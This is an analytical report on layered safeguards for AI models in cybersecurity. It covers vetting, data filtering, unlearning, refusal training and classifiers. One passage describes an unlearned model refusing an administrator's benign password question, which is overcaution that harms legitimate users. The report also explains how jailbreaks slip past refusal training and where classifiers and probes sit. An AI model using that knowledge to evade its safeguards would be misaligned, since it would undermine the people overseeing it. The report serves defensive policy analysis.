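# Layered safeguards for dual-use AI: why restricting knowledge or vetting users alone falls short in cybersecurity

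## Why cybersecurity is hard to separate into safe and dangerous uses

Cybersecurity is the practice of protecting computers, networks and software from intrusion, deliberate damage and theft. Much of the work concerns vulnerabilities, which are flaws in software that someone can use to break its security. An exploit is code or a procedure that uses a vulnerability. A zero-day exploit uses one that the software's maintainers don't yet know about, so they have no fix ready. Defenders and attackers search for the same vulnerabilities, defenders to repair them and attackers to break in. This makes the field dual use, meaning that the same knowledge or technique can serve both beneficial and harmful ends.

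AI models now do a good deal of this work, and a single model can help find flaws, exploit them and repair them. In November 2026, OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber to a small group of vetted customers. CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating* reports the company's own figures. OpenAI's researchers used the model to find 81 previously unknown vulnerabilities in the Firefox browser that Mozilla, its developer, rated as high severity. The model also helped develop working exploits for 948 vulnerabilities, 588 of them new, in the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that runs a large share of the world's servers. OpenAI sent the Linux maintainers 304 critical findings with proposed patches.

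How much danger a model adds depends on its uplift, the help it gives beyond what its user could get from other sources. Anthropic's post on the safeguards of its model Claude Fable 5 illustrates this with Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used logging software that became public in December 2021. If an attacker had tricked a model into finding Log4Shell when no other tool could, the attacker would have gained a great deal. The same output would provide no uplift today, because every scanner detects the flaw.

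### From a model's skill to a break-in

A model's skill can cause harm only if a person gets access to it and uses it. Five things have to happen before the skill leads to harm, and developers have some kind of safeguard for each.

| What has to happen | What developers can do about it |
|---|---|
| The model has the skill | Filter dangerous material out of the training data, or make the trained model unlearn it |
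| A person reaches the model | Check identities, vet users, give some capabilities only to verified people |
| The person asks | Train the model to decline (refusal training), or screen the request with a safety classifier, a separate and usually smaller system that can block it |
| The person receives an answer | Screen the output with a classifier, or hand the request to a less capable model (fallback) |
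| The person acts on the answer | Monitor use across requests, sessions and accounts, then ban the account or alert the authorities |

Knowledge restriction means any attempt to keep dangerous knowledge from users. It can be done by removing the knowledge (the first row) or by withholding it from answers (further down).

The safeguards differ in what they can take into account. Filtering the training data withholds the same knowledge from a hospital's IT department and an extortionist. Monitoring can draw on weeks of a person's behavior, but by then the person may already have what they wanted. Models that act on their own can work for hours or even days, as OpenAI noted in *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026). They blur the distinction between the last two rows, because a model that runs commands itself provides the answer and performs the act in the same step.

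### OpenAI's argument of December 2025

OpenAI's *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance* (2025), posted on December 10, argues that no single kind of safeguard is enough. It followed a rapid rise in scores on capture-the-flag challenges, in which a player has to break into a deliberately weakened system and retrieve a hidden piece of text. GPT-5 scored 27% in August 2025, and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max scored 76% in November. Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025) connects the rise to the models' growing ability to work for long stretches without help, which makes brute-force attacks possible, where the attacker tries a very large number of possibilities. The scores show how fast the skill was growing, but the challenges are built to be solvable, so 76% does not establish that a model can get into a company that is watching for intruders.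 OpenAI announced that it would plan as though each new model could reach the level it calls High.

OpenAI has described High, a threshold in its internal rulebook for dangerous capabilities, in two ways. The December post described a High model as one that can develop working zero-day exploits, usable remotely, against well-defended systems, or can meaningfully assist with complex, stealthy intrusions into companies or industrial plants. The rulebook itself, the *Preparedness Framework* (2025), emphasizes volume and defines a model as High if it removes existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations, for instance by automating whole operations against reasonably hardened targets, or by automating the discovery and exploitation of vulnerabilities that matter in practice. A model that carried out ordinary intrusions in bulk would meet the rulebook's definition but might well not meet the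 December one.

The next level in the same framework, Critical, applies to a model that can, without human help, produce working zero-day exploits of every severity against many well-protected critical systems in real use. It also applies to a model that can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target from start to finish, given only a general goal. This level was a distant prospect when OpenAI wrote the December post. In August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out the level for its upcoming model Astra. Astra then became the first OpenAI model in the category, according to SecurityWeek's *OpenAI's Astra Becomes First Model to Cross Critical Cybersecurity Threshold*. The definitions may not last, since OpenAI has begun to rewrite the framework, as Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI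 is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*.

The argument for layers takes up one sentence of the December post. Cybersecurity "touches almost every field", OpenAI wrote, and for that reason no one kind of safeguard will do by itself, whether it keeps knowledge from users or vets the people who get access. The company needs defense in depth, an arrangement of several safeguards in which harm requires all of them to fail. Spelled out, the reasoning has four premises:

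1. Attack and defense use the same knowledge.
2. People who legitimately need that knowledge work in almost every field.
3. Every safeguard errs. It stops some legitimate uses (false positives) and lets some harmful ones through (false negatives).
4. The safeguards err in different enough ways for a combination to catch what each of them misses.

OpenAI states the first two more or less outright. It comes close to stating the third when it concedes that no system can guarantee complete prevention of misuse "without severely impacting defensive uses". It doesn't state the fourth, although the conclusion depends on it. Two safeguards that each miss one harmful request in ten will together miss one in a hundred if their errors are unrelated, but still one in ten if they miss the same requests.

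Other OpenAI texts come closer to the missing premise but don't argue for it. *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes layers that "reduce dependence on any single safeguard", so that when one fails the others can prevent harm, limit it or raise an alarm. *How we think about safety and alignment*, which sets out the company's general principles, describes stacking interventions to get safety through redundancy. The idea predates both texts. *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* (Ee, O'Brien and colleagues, 2023) took it from the US nuclear regulator, whose rule is that nobody should rely exclusively on one layer, however robust. AI developers also typically combine mitigations as complementary layers, according to the *FMF Technical Report on Mitigations* (2025) from the Frontier Model Forum, the industry's joint safety body.

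The December post is in some tension with OpenAI's own framework. For each plausible route to severe harm, the framework accepts "one or more" of three claims: that users cannot get the capability out of the model, that monitors will catch abusers before the harm grows too large, or that the people with access will not misuse it. So one sufficiently strong safeguard would formally be enough. The December argument is best read as specific to cybersecurity, where OpenAI expects no single safeguard to be that strong. Whether that expectation is right depends on how much attack and defense overlap, and on how many people's work falls in the overlap.

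### The same request from an owner and an intruder

When OpenAI introduced its program for verified users, it pointed out that the request "find vulnerabilities in my code" could be part of responsible patching or the first step towards exploiting somebody's system.

A person who asks an AI to find flaws in "my code" may not own it. The code could be their own project, a client's, or stolen. Open-source code belongs in a sense to everyone, and it may be running on a million machines that the person does not own. In all these cases, the useful answer is the same list of flaws, with the location of each and an explanation of what is wrong. Whether that list is safe to provide depends on who controls the systems that run the code and what the person will do with the list, and neither can be determined from the text. Asking does not help much, because a liar and an honest developer will give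 the same reply. Supplying only the fix does not solve the problem either, because, as Anthropic notes, attackers can sometimes build an exploit just from seeing a security patch.

Cybersecurity tasks range from ordinary programming to crime, and fixing a simple flaw is fairly close to ordinary programming. Suppose a small online shop's order page copies whatever a customer types straight into a database query. A developer asks a model to review the page, and the model marks the line and rewrites it so that the database treats the typed text only as data. Everyone who writes or maintains code has a reason to ask for this, including the shop's one part-time programmer. Anthropic sorts cyber requests into four classes for its classifiers, and it treats secure coding and the repair of simple flaws as benign.

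Developers, auditors, open-source maintainers and bug bounty hunters (independent researchers whom companies pay for the flaws they report) all need to search whole codebases for unreported flaws. Anthropic classifies this work by uplift, meaning how much a model adds to what other tools can already do. It treats finding vulnerabilities that other models or tools can already find as low-risk dual use, and finding those that other widely available models would miss as high-risk. The line between the two therefore moves whenever a competitor releases a better model, even though the task stays the same.

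A proof of concept goes further and demonstrates that a flaw is real. In the shop's case, it would be an input that makes the page show a single order it should hide. Maintainers need proofs of concept to tell true reports from false ones, and security teams need them to decide what to fix first. But a proof of concept is also a small exploit, which makes it hard to classify as safe or dangerous. Under the scheme for verified users in Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026), everyday code review needs no verification and validating an exploit may require it, yet the tier that covers validation is open to individual researchers and volunteers.

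An exploit chain combines several flaws, each opening the way to the next. The shop's database flaw might give an attacker an administrator's login, and a second flaw might let the attacker run commands on the server through the administrator's page. The people with a legitimate need for exploit chains are specialists: penetration testers, whom organizations hire to break into their own systems; red teams, which imitate a complete attack; and researchers who study exploitation. Anthropic admits only organizations to the tiers that cover this work.

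At the top, somebody runs the chain against the shop's live site. A penetration tester with written permission does this for a living, and a criminal types the same commands. The difference, in Anthropic's words, is "who is doing the work, and under what authorization". Only what an intruder does afterwards is easier to classify. Hardly any defender needs to encrypt a company's files for ransom, wipe its disks or sabotage a water plant, and Anthropic's scheme prohibits extortion and mass destruction of data even for its most thoroughly vetted users.

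The premise that attack and defense share their knowledge holds up well, but the two sides don't always gain equally from a shared technique. Anthropic maintains that all security capabilities are dual use, yet it prohibits a whole class of them on the ground that they help attackers far more than defenders. That class includes methods of evading detection and of smuggling data out of a network, though the company grants that defenders regularly use both. How sinister a request sounds is also a poor guide to which side it helps. For example, taking malicious software apart to see how it works sounds alarming but counts as benign.

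### How many people need the skill

SlashData's *Global Developer Population* (2025), the nearest thing to a census of software developers, estimates that there were 48.4 million worldwide in the third quarter of 2025. SlashData, a market research firm, surveys more than 10,000 developers in each round and calibrates the results against employment statistics and activity on programming sites. Its figure includes amateurs. Of the 47 million developers it counted at the start of 2025, 36.5 million were professionals, according to Bilic Arar's *There are 47 Million Developers in the World*. *Developer Ecosystem*, from the programming tools company JetBrains, puts the number of professionals at only 20.8 million. GitHub's *Octoverse* (2025) reports more than 180 million developers on its code-hosting site, 36 million of whom joined within a year. That number is best treated as an upper bound,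 because people can join the site without being working programmers.

Far fewer people secure software for a living. ISC2, a professional body that certifies them, estimated the world's cybersecurity workforce at 5.5 million in 2024, according to ASIS International's *Cyber Practitioners Look to Become More Strategic, Build Non-Technical Skill Sets*.

Estimates of the number of developers differ by a factor of almost nine, but this hardly matters for the argument. Even if every security worker is also a professional developer, a company that vetted the entire security profession would still leave some 15 million professional developers without access on the lowest count, and about 31 million on SlashData's. Many of them are the only person in their organization who could fix a flaw. Defenders also lack skills that a model could supply. In ISC2's *Cybersecurity Professionals Navigate Evolving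 Workplaces While Seizing New Opportunities* (2025), a survey of 16,029 practitioners and decision-makers, respondents ranked the need for critical skills above the need for more people.

These figures count people, not industries, so they don't show that the need reaches "almost every field". The evidence for such breadth is looser. Anthropic's list of sensitive security work covers industrial control systems, telephone networks, payment systems and financial exchanges, and it would be hard to name a large industry that runs no software of its own. The phrase seems fair for code review and finding vulnerabilities, but it does not fit the most advanced work, such as building exploit chains, because a bakery has no use for one and a bank that wants one can hire a testing firm.

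Some cybersecurity activities pose little danger and have tens of millions of legitimate users. Others are very dangerous but are practiced by a small profession, and if all the harm came from those, vetting alone might work. Vulnerability finding and writing proofs of concept fall in between and are harder to handle, because a large and scattered population does this work routinely and it is also very useful to attackers. Most of the support for OpenAI's conclusion comes from these two activities.

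### The comparison with biology

Biology, the other field in which AI developers worry most about misuse, seems at first easier to restrict. Under OpenAI's framework, a model is High in biology and chemistry if it gives novices, people with only a basic technical background, meaningful help in creating a known biological or chemical threat. That outcome is specific, and a developer can list many of the agents and procedures that lead to it. OpenAI's tests cover five stages of making a biological weapon: ideation, acquisition, magnification, formulation and release. Every stage after ideation requires materials, equipment and practical skill, so someone still has to apply a model's advice in a laboratory before it can hurt anyone. Working exploit code, by contrast, is already a weapon and requires no laboratory.

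Fewer people also have a legitimate use for the dangerous knowledge in biology than in cybersecurity. Banks, airlines and bakeries all run software that needs patching, but none of them needs to know how to multiply a pathogen. OpenAI doesn't count the biologists who do, so this claim about biology is based on the nature of the work, not on a measurement. The contrast with cybersecurity is even stronger for nuclear weapons. The framework notes that the expertise for a working bomb is classified and that fissile material is hard to get, so legal and physical barriers already restrict much of the access.

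The contrast with biology is easy to exaggerate. Biology is also dual use, and OpenAI says the same biological capabilities can lead to discoveries and cures but also lower the barriers to weapons. Someone developing a vaccine may need to grow the same organism a terrorist would want. In cybersecurity, developers can also separate the most dangerous uses from the rest. Anthropic's prohibited class covers ransomware, destructive attacks and sabotage of physical infrastructure, and its high-risk class covers work the company wants to reserve for known users.

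The reply is partly right, and it means that biology and cybersecurity differ in degree. In either field, a developer can set a limit that most legitimate users would accept, but an attacker can do more with what is still allowed in cybersecurity. A person who learns general microbiology from a model is still a long way from a weapon, while one who learns where a program is vulnerable has completed a good part of the attack and can get the rest from a public report, a less restricted model or their own experience. Blocking the most dangerous help is therefore worthwhile in cybersecurity, but it solves less of the problem than it would in biology.

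### Deny by default, open access, or layers

People disagree about what a model should do when it cannot tell who is asking. One policy is to deny by default, which means blocking a request unless it is plainly harmless or the user has established a legitimate need. Anthropic came close to this with Claude Fable 5. The company expects to block penetration testing and exploit development "until we have better controls to limit access to known good actors", and it also blocks many milder requests as a safety margin. The argument for this policy is that a developer who is wrongly refused loses an afternoon or uses another tool, while wrongly helping an attacker may cause irreversible damage. A company can also loosen a strict rule later, but it cannot take back an exploit its model has already provided.

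Defenders bear the burden of these restrictions. Anthropic acknowledges that its safety margin blocks benign work it would prefer to allow, and OpenAI writes that such restrictions have long created friction for people acting in good faith. The harm can be greater than a lost afternoon if a developer is rushing to fix a flaw that attackers already know about.

Advocates of open access can point out that the security community has held for decades that finding vulnerabilities and disclosing them responsibly does more good than harm, because defenders gain more from the reports than attackers do. Anthropic endorses this view, and quotes the US government in support of it, when explaining why it does not block all vulnerability finding. Advocates can also argue that if attackers will have the skill anyway, a restriction mostly hinders the people who obey it. In February 2026, OpenAI expected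 that many cyber-capable models would soon be broadly available from different providers, including open-weight models, which anyone can download and run outside the developer's control.

Both points are weaker for the most dangerous capabilities. The disclosure tradition developed around human researchers finding flaws at a human pace and reporting them to maintainers, and it does not obviously extend to a machine that writes working exploits on request. Anthropic accepts it for finding vulnerabilities but still blocks the automatic generation of exploits. The argument that restrictions are futile holds only if freely available models are as good as restricted ones. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, of October 2026, assumes that they are not yet as good. It describes a "defender's window", a limited time in which to get advanced AI to defenders before strong offensive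 capabilities spread. That is a reason to give defenders access quickly and to keep the same capabilities from attackers while the window lasts. Even the action plan in OpenAI's *Cybersecurity in the intelligence age*, whose first pillar is "democratizing cyber defense", envisions tools for trusted actors across society, which is broad access but well short of open access.

Layered safeguards try to avoid applying one rule to every cybersecurity task. Code review stays open to everyone, refusals and classifiers handle plainly abusive requests, verified users can get help with exploits, and monitoring covers all use. No single safeguard then has to distinguish a software maintainer from a thief on its own. However, each added layer that can block requests brings its own false positives, and the protection depends on the unstated assumption that the layers fail on different occasions.

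Developers that deny by default also use layered safeguards. Anthropic describes its classifiers as one part of a set that includes access controls, safety training and later review of how people use the model. Anthropic and OpenAI disagree about how to handle requests from unvetted users that fall between clearly safe and clearly dangerous. In December 2025, OpenAI wanted its models to stay "maximally helpful" for legitimate defensive work and to refuse what would enable clear abuse. For Fable 5, Anthropic chose to block a large share of these intermediate requests and accepted that it would turn away some honest users.

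## Removing dangerous knowledge from the model

OpenAI and Anthropic have to decide which requests to answer because their models could answer all of them. A developer could avoid that decision by releasing a model that lacks the dangerous knowledge. Researchers have come fairly close to this in biology, but the results in cybersecurity are much weaker because finding a flaw in a program depends largely on the same programming skill that makes the model useful.

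### Three ways to make a model lack a subject

A language model acquires most of its knowledge in pretraining, when it learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) across an enormous collection of text. This knowledge is stored in the model's parameters, billions of adjustable numbers. Developers then train the model on smaller datasets to follow instructions and complete tasks. They can remove a subject before, during or after pretraining.

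Filtering happens before pretraining. The developer collects examples of the unwanted subject, builds a program that recognizes similar text, and deletes the matches from the training data. Because the data contains hundreds of millions of documents, the program has to use little compute on each one, and programs that simple make mistakes. The model still learns the unwanted subject if the program deletes too little, and it loses useful neighboring subjects if the program deletes too much.

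In unlearning, the developer trains a finished model to do badly on a set of texts it should forget while keeping its behavior on other texts the same. Shankar (2026) explains in *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* that researchers turned to this method because retraining a large model for every removal is too expensive, and developers cannot simply cut the knowledge out when it is scattered across many parameters that also serve other subjects. The scattering also makes unlearning unreliable, since the extra training tends to hide the knowledge and leave most of it in place.

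*Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) instead reserves a small share of the model's parameters for the unwanted subject during pretraining. The developer labels the documents that deal with the subject, and training on them changes only the reserved parameters. Ordinary text trains the rest. At the end, the developer sets the reserved parameters to zero, which removes most of the model's knowledge of the subject.

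This localization tolerates labeling errors better than filtering does. If a filter misses a dangerous document, the model permanently learns its contents. With localization, much of what the model learns from an unlabeled dangerous document still ends up in the part set aside for that subject. The researchers tested the idea only on small models, in one case by removing biology from a model trained on Wikipedia, so how well it works at commercial scale remains unknown. Unlike filtering, localization can produce two models from a single training run, a complete one for vetted users and a reduced one for everyone else.

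### What filtering achieved in biology

*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) reports the most detailed public experiment on filtering. Researchers from the research group EleutherAI, the UK AI Security Institute and Oxford trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters, on 550 billion tokens of text. The models differed mainly in whether and how strictly the team had filtered that text. The filters targeted knowledge that is harmless in itself but close to what someone planning a biological attack would need, such as facts about virology, the genetic engineering of viruses and the history of bioweapons.

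The filter had two stages. First, a simple program searched every training document for keywords that a language model had extracted from 24,453 scientific documents on these subjects. More than 90% of the training documents contained too few keywords to need further review and went straight into the training set. A small classifier, trained on examples labeled by experts, then judged the rest. Running it took less than 1% of the computing power used for training. In the strictest version, the team skipped the classifier and removed every document with two or more keywords, about 8% of the pretraining collection.

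Measuring what a model doesn't know is difficult. The standard multiple-choice test has four options per question, so guessing should score 25%, but always picking the longest option scores 46%. O'Brien and colleagues therefore removed the questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also ran a harder version that didn't show the model the list of options, so it couldn't compare them. The filtered models did no better than chance on that version. Filtering also clearly lowered scores on the multiple-choice version, though not as much as the best unlearning methods did.

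The team found that deleting the text did not lower the models' scores on the 53 subjects outside biology in a widely used general exam, or on tests of common sense and reading comprehension. It warns, however, that deleting so much text may have effects that standard tests don't detect.

Filtering's main advantage was durability. Anyone who has a model's parameters can fine-tune it, or train it further on material they choose. Fine-tuning typically undid safeguards added after pretraining within a few hundred steps. The filtered models withstood up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens of text on the removed subject. O'Brien and colleagues concede that this is not a very large amount in absolute terms, but it is more than ten times what earlier methods withstood.

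Anthropic researchers Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) found a smaller effect in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*. They used a classifier to remove harmful information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from the pretraining data, then trained models on the rest. Accuracy on the dangerous questions fell from 33.7% to 30.8%, a drop of about three points that they report as a 33% reduction relative to chance. Scores on general knowledge, code and prose held up. If guessing gives 25%, the unfiltered model scored less than nine points above chance. A model that knew so little to begin with is a weak test of removal, so the result neither confirms nor undermines the one from *Deep Ignorance*.

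Both teams deleted whole documents, which wastes good text when only one passage in a long document is harmful. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) describes removing individual tokens instead. Using medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject, the researchers found that removing tokens worked better than deleting documents. Their largest model, with 1.8 billion parameters, would have needed about 7,000 times as much computing power to match an unfiltered model's medical competence, and it kept its abilities in related fields.

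Outsiders cannot easily tell how far commercial developers go in removing dangerous knowledge. OpenAI has disclosed that it filtered hazardous biosecurity knowledge from the training data for its 2025 open-weight model. But Stella Biderman, who leads EleutherAI and helped write *Deep Ignorance*, told Fortune (2025) that big companies are "incredibly secretive" about pretraining. Most public evidence therefore comes from models far smaller than those that worry governments.

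### Unlearning and the test that shaped it

The multiple-choice questions come from the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, or WMDP, which Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) published with an unlearning method in *The WMDP Benchmark*. Most of the questions concern cybersecurity. According to *Distinguishable Deletion* (2026), there are around 1,990 on cybersecurity, 1,270 on biology and 408 on chemistry. The unlearning method scrambles the model's internal activity on dangerous text and keeps it steady on ordinary text. Treated models scored much worse on the WMDP questions and nearly as well as before on general ones.

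Many researchers have since proposed refinements, and WMDP became the usual benchmark for comparing them. Results have been mixed. O'Brien and colleagues, reviewing the field, describe existing unlearning methods as prone to serious side effects and hard to evaluate. Anyone who has the model's parameters can also usually restore the supposedly removed knowledge with modest resources.

*Latent Instruction Representation Alignment* (2026) tests unlearning on the cybersecurity questions in particular. As intended, the method greatly reduced a model's performance on the offensive questions and had little effect on its performance on general questions about computing. On its face, this is evidence that a developer can separate dangerous computer knowledge from the harmless kind.

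However, the content of the questions matters. *AGT^AO* (2026), which describes another unlearning method, gives an example of an answer that a treated model should no longer produce. The answer explains that a password of more than 15 characters prevents Windows from creating an LM hash, an outdated and easily broken way of storing passwords. An attacker might use this fact to understand why an attempt failed, but an administrator, who would use it to set a password rule, probably needs it more. The treated model replies that it cannot answer because the question concerns system vulnerabilities, so an administrator who asks is refused too.

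The example also shows that the test measures recall, and a person could memorize all the answers without ever finding a flaw in a program. A model could fail every question of this kind and still read an unfamiliar program and find the flaw in it. Low scores on WMDP's cybersecurity questions are therefore weak evidence that a model cannot break into a system.

### Why cybersecurity may not follow biology

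O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering can suppress precise knowledge that comes from a small part of the training data, but not general tendencies that a model can pick up anywhere. This would explain why filtering failed when other researchers used it to try to stop models from producing toxic text. The properties of a particular virus, however, appear in a limited number of scientific papers, and without those papers a model has hardly any way to work the properties out.

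Most of the skill of finding software flaws cannot be removed from a model without also removing ordinary programming skill. For example, a small online shop's order page might copy what a customer types straight into a database query. To find the flaw, a model has to follow the typed text through the program, recognize that the database will receive it as part of a command, and work out what happens if a customer types something the programmer did not expect. Programmers do the same when they track down ordinary bugs. A model that had never read about this kind of attack could still discover it by reasoning about how databases read commands. To prevent that, the developer would have to remove the model's understanding of databases, which would also leave it unable to write the order page.

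Some cybersecurity knowledge does resemble the biological kind. Catalogs of known vulnerabilities, the code of existing malware and the tricks for defeating a specific memory protection are precise and come from a fairly small body of text. A filter could remove much of this material, which should hamper exploit development more than vulnerability discovery, since an exploit usually has to get past several particular defenses. Epoch AI, a research organization, likewise warns against conflating the two skills when judging models.

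Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic withheld from general release in April 2026 because of its cyber skills, is the best-known evidence that these skills can appear without special training. *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* reports that Anthropic did not train the model on security tasks, and that its abilities grew out of training in coding, reasoning and autonomous work. A developer's account of its own training is hard to check, but the UK AI Security Institute reached a similar view after OpenAI's GPT-5.5, like Mythos Preview, completed a simulated attack on a company network. The institute judged such skills to be a byproduct of wider progress in autonomy, reasoning and coding, The Decoder reported.

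When Anthropic later released Claude Opus 4.7, it disclosed that it had experimented during training with ways to "differentially reduce" the model's cyber capabilities, that is, to reduce them more than its other abilities. Opus 4.7 was less capable at cyber tasks than Mythos Preview, but it was also less capable in general, so the gap does not show that the experiment worked.

Later models provide better evidence. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5* explains that the company intentionally avoided training both Opus 4.8 and its successor Opus 5 on cyber tasks. If the skill came from such training, it should have stayed roughly where it was. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5 compares the two models with Mythos 5, the company's strongest cyber model at the time, with all safeguards switched off:

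| Test | Opus 4.8 | Opus 5 | Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open-source projects: targets on which the model found a flaw | 38.5% | 79.4% | 80% |
| Open-source projects: complete exploits | 0 | 4 | 13 |
| Firefox 147: attempts that produced a working exploit | 8.8% | 52.4% | 88.4% |
| Chrome's JavaScript engine: complete exploits | 2 | 99 | 132 |

Opus 5 found flaws about twice as often as its predecessor and almost exactly as often as Mythos 5. In the UK institute's simulated network attacks, it performed about as well as Mythos 5 overall and took over one company network from start to finish in eight of ten attempts. Claude Sonnet 5, a weaker model overall, produced no complete exploits in the Chrome test, although Anthropic also attributes its cyber skill to general capabilities. General ability seems to have mattered far more than whether training included cyber tasks.

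The case for separation looks strongest in exploit development. Opus 5 came close to Mythos 5 at finding flaws but remained well behind at exploiting them, and Anthropic found in September 2026 that Mythos 5.1 still substantially outperformed Opus 5 on almost all cyber tests. Perhaps a developer can somewhat limit a model's ability to exploit flaws without losing its ability to find them. Yet complete exploits in the Chrome test rose from 2 to 99 between two models, neither of which had cyber training. Mythos Preview had no security training either, so the remaining gap may have other causes, such as model size.

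Avoiding cyber tasks is also a milder measure than filtering. Opus 5's pretraining data presumably still included a great deal about security, so the comparison doesn't show what would happen if a developer removed that material too.

### Moonshot's attempt on a large model

Moonshot AI, a company in Beijing, tried something closer to that with Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open-weight model of roughly three trillion parameters introduced on October 24, 2026. The company announced that it had deliberately reduced the model's ability to attack computer systems, according to *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (Baptista, 2026).

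Moonshot found security material in two later stages of training, according to The News International's *Moonshot AI restricts open-weight hacking ability in new Kimi model*. One was mid-training, which follows the main part of pretraining and uses more carefully selected text. The other was reinforcement learning, in which a model practices tasks and receives a reward when it succeeds. Some of these tasks involved vulnerability research. The company removed the security material from both stages and kept the general programming content.

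Moonshot curbed the hacking ability of its new Kimi model, then compared it with a similar version that had not gone through this treatment. On Moonshot's internal test, in which a model has to find and exploit vulnerabilities in a controlled environment, the curbed model scored 81.0% and the other version 90.5%, according to The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model*. No outside group has verified the numbers.

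This is probably the most direct public test of whether removal reduces cyber skill in a large model, and it shows a real but limited effect. The reduced model failed twice as many tasks as the other version (19% against 9.5%) and still completed four out of five. It also beat Moonshot's previous model, so one generation of general progress more than made up for the loss. But the test may understate the difference. The other version's score of 90.5% is close to the maximum, and if the reduced model mostly failed the hardest tasks, its disadvantage against a well-defended target could be larger than 9.5 points.

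Moonshot said it wanted to avoid releasing weights that would push the frontier of cyber capability further, which is a much easier goal than making the model harmless. Other Chinese developers have adopted similar policies. Ding and Anderson report in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* that Tencent reduced cyber functions in its Hy4 model before releasing it in November 2026, and that recent models from Tencent, Alibaba and Moonshot combine weaker offense with better defense. That combination is plausible for tasks like repairing code or recognizing an attack in progress. It is hard to see how a model could become worse at finding vulnerabilities for attackers but better at finding them for defenders, because both want the same list of flaws.

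### Search tools bring the facts back

Even successful removal only affects what a model has memorized. To test what happens when a model can look things up, O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers. When the prompt included the relevant abstract, the filtered models answered well, even though they had never learned the facts in it. A model with a search tool could fetch the same abstract on its own.

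O'Brien and colleagues partly answer this by arguing that if a search engine returns the dangerous information, a person could also find it without the model, so the model adds little uplift. This is reasonable for a question about a virus but less convincing for software. Anyone can look up a published vulnerability, and many people can understand the description, but turning it into a working exploit takes skill. A strong programming model still has that skill after filtering, and a search tool gives it access to the facts that the filter removed.

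A developer can also stop the model from using dangerous information that appears in its prompt. In the biology experiment, the team added an unlearning method called circuit breaking to some of the filtered models, which then did badly even with the abstract in the prompt. This safeguard would be a poor fit for cybersecurity, because a system administrator who pastes in a public warning and asks whether the company's servers are affected needs a model that can understand the warning.

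O'Brien and colleagues also see a use for this weakness. A company that runs a model on its own servers could filter dual-use facts out of the training data, store them in a separate database and let the model consult it only for trusted users. Removal would then become a form of access control. This approach suits reference knowledge, such as the details of a particular attack technique, better than reasoning about code, which can't be stored in a database.

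### What defenders would lose

If a developer managed to remove a model's ability to find flaws, defenders would lose a tool that has already proved useful. Before Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, its researchers used the model to find more than 500 previously unknown high-severity flaws in open-source libraries, with little or no prompting, according to Axios' *Anthropic's new model is a pro at finding security flaws* (2026). The maintainers of such libraries are often volunteers who could not have paid for an audit of that size.

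Removing security knowledge might also harm people who never ask about security. A programming model without knowledge of how attackers abuse database queries is likely to write queries that they can abuse. If millions of developers use the model, those vulnerable queries end up in their products. With Opus 5, Anthropic instead opened vulnerability finding in source code to all users, so that its customers could write more secure software.

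Removal also affects legitimate users and attackers alike. If a classifier wrongly blocks a hospital's security team, the developer can make an exception, but if the model lacks the knowledge, the developer needs a second model or an outside database. Moonshot argues that open-weight models improve security because they help more organizations inspect their own software, including old systems that get little attention. Those organizations would need the same skill that Moonshot reduced.

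### Where removal is still worth having

Removal has advantages that no other safeguard offers. The developer does not have to identify users or guess their intentions, and users do not have to upload a passport or wait for approval. A clever prompt cannot extract a fact the model never learned, whereas refusals and classifiers depend on recognizing that a request is dangerous.

Removing dangerous knowledge helps most with open-weight models. EleutherAI's *Deep Ignorance* points out that most safeguards added after training can plausibly work only while people use a model through an interface the developer monitors. Once people can download the parameters, the developer can no longer watch what they do, close an account or recall the copies. But every copy still lacks whatever the model didn't learn in training. Removal can also help a company that keeps its model on its own servers, because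 an attacker who gets past the classifier will get less help from the model.

In cybersecurity, the best candidates for removal are specific details that attackers need and defenders seldom use, such as working ransomware code. Honest programmers would lose little without them. A determined criminal can find much of this material elsewhere, so removing it would improve security only modestly. The model would also keep almost all of its general skill at finding flaws.

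For an open-weight developer, a modest reduction may still be the best option. The main alternatives are to release the model with the full skill for anyone to download or to keep the weights private, as Alibaba did with its latest flagship Qwen model. A company that runs its own model can also leave the knowledge in and try to control which requests the model answers.

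## Refusing or blocking dangerous requests

Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests and run separate systems that can block a request or cut off an answer. These safeguards have become much harder to get past, but they rely on the text of a conversation, which seldom shows who is asking.

### From refusal training to fallback

In refusal training, the developer gives the model practice requests and rewards it for declining the ones it should and answering the rest. Models that run commands need more than this, because their commands can do damage even when their answers look harmless. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), a report on the flagship model's tests and safeguards, describes simulated work environments in which the model learns to act safely as well as answer safely. OpenAI also trained a stricter setting that it can switch on for accounts it considers risky.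 In that setting, Astra refuses most of the dual-use requests it would normally accept.

Refusal training relies on the model itself to refuse dangerous requests. A jailbreak, a way of prompting that gets past a model's safeguards, can make it answer a request it should have refused. A safety classifier is a separate system, so a prompt that works on the model doesn't necessarily get past the classifier.

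Classifiers can examine a conversation at several points. An input classifier checks the request. An output classifier checks the answer as the model writes it, which helps when an innocent-looking question leads to a dangerous reply. Other classifiers, often called probes, check the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally while processing text. These small programs can learn to recognize patterns that tend to accompany harmful work. Running them takes little extra computation because the model has to compute the activations anyway.

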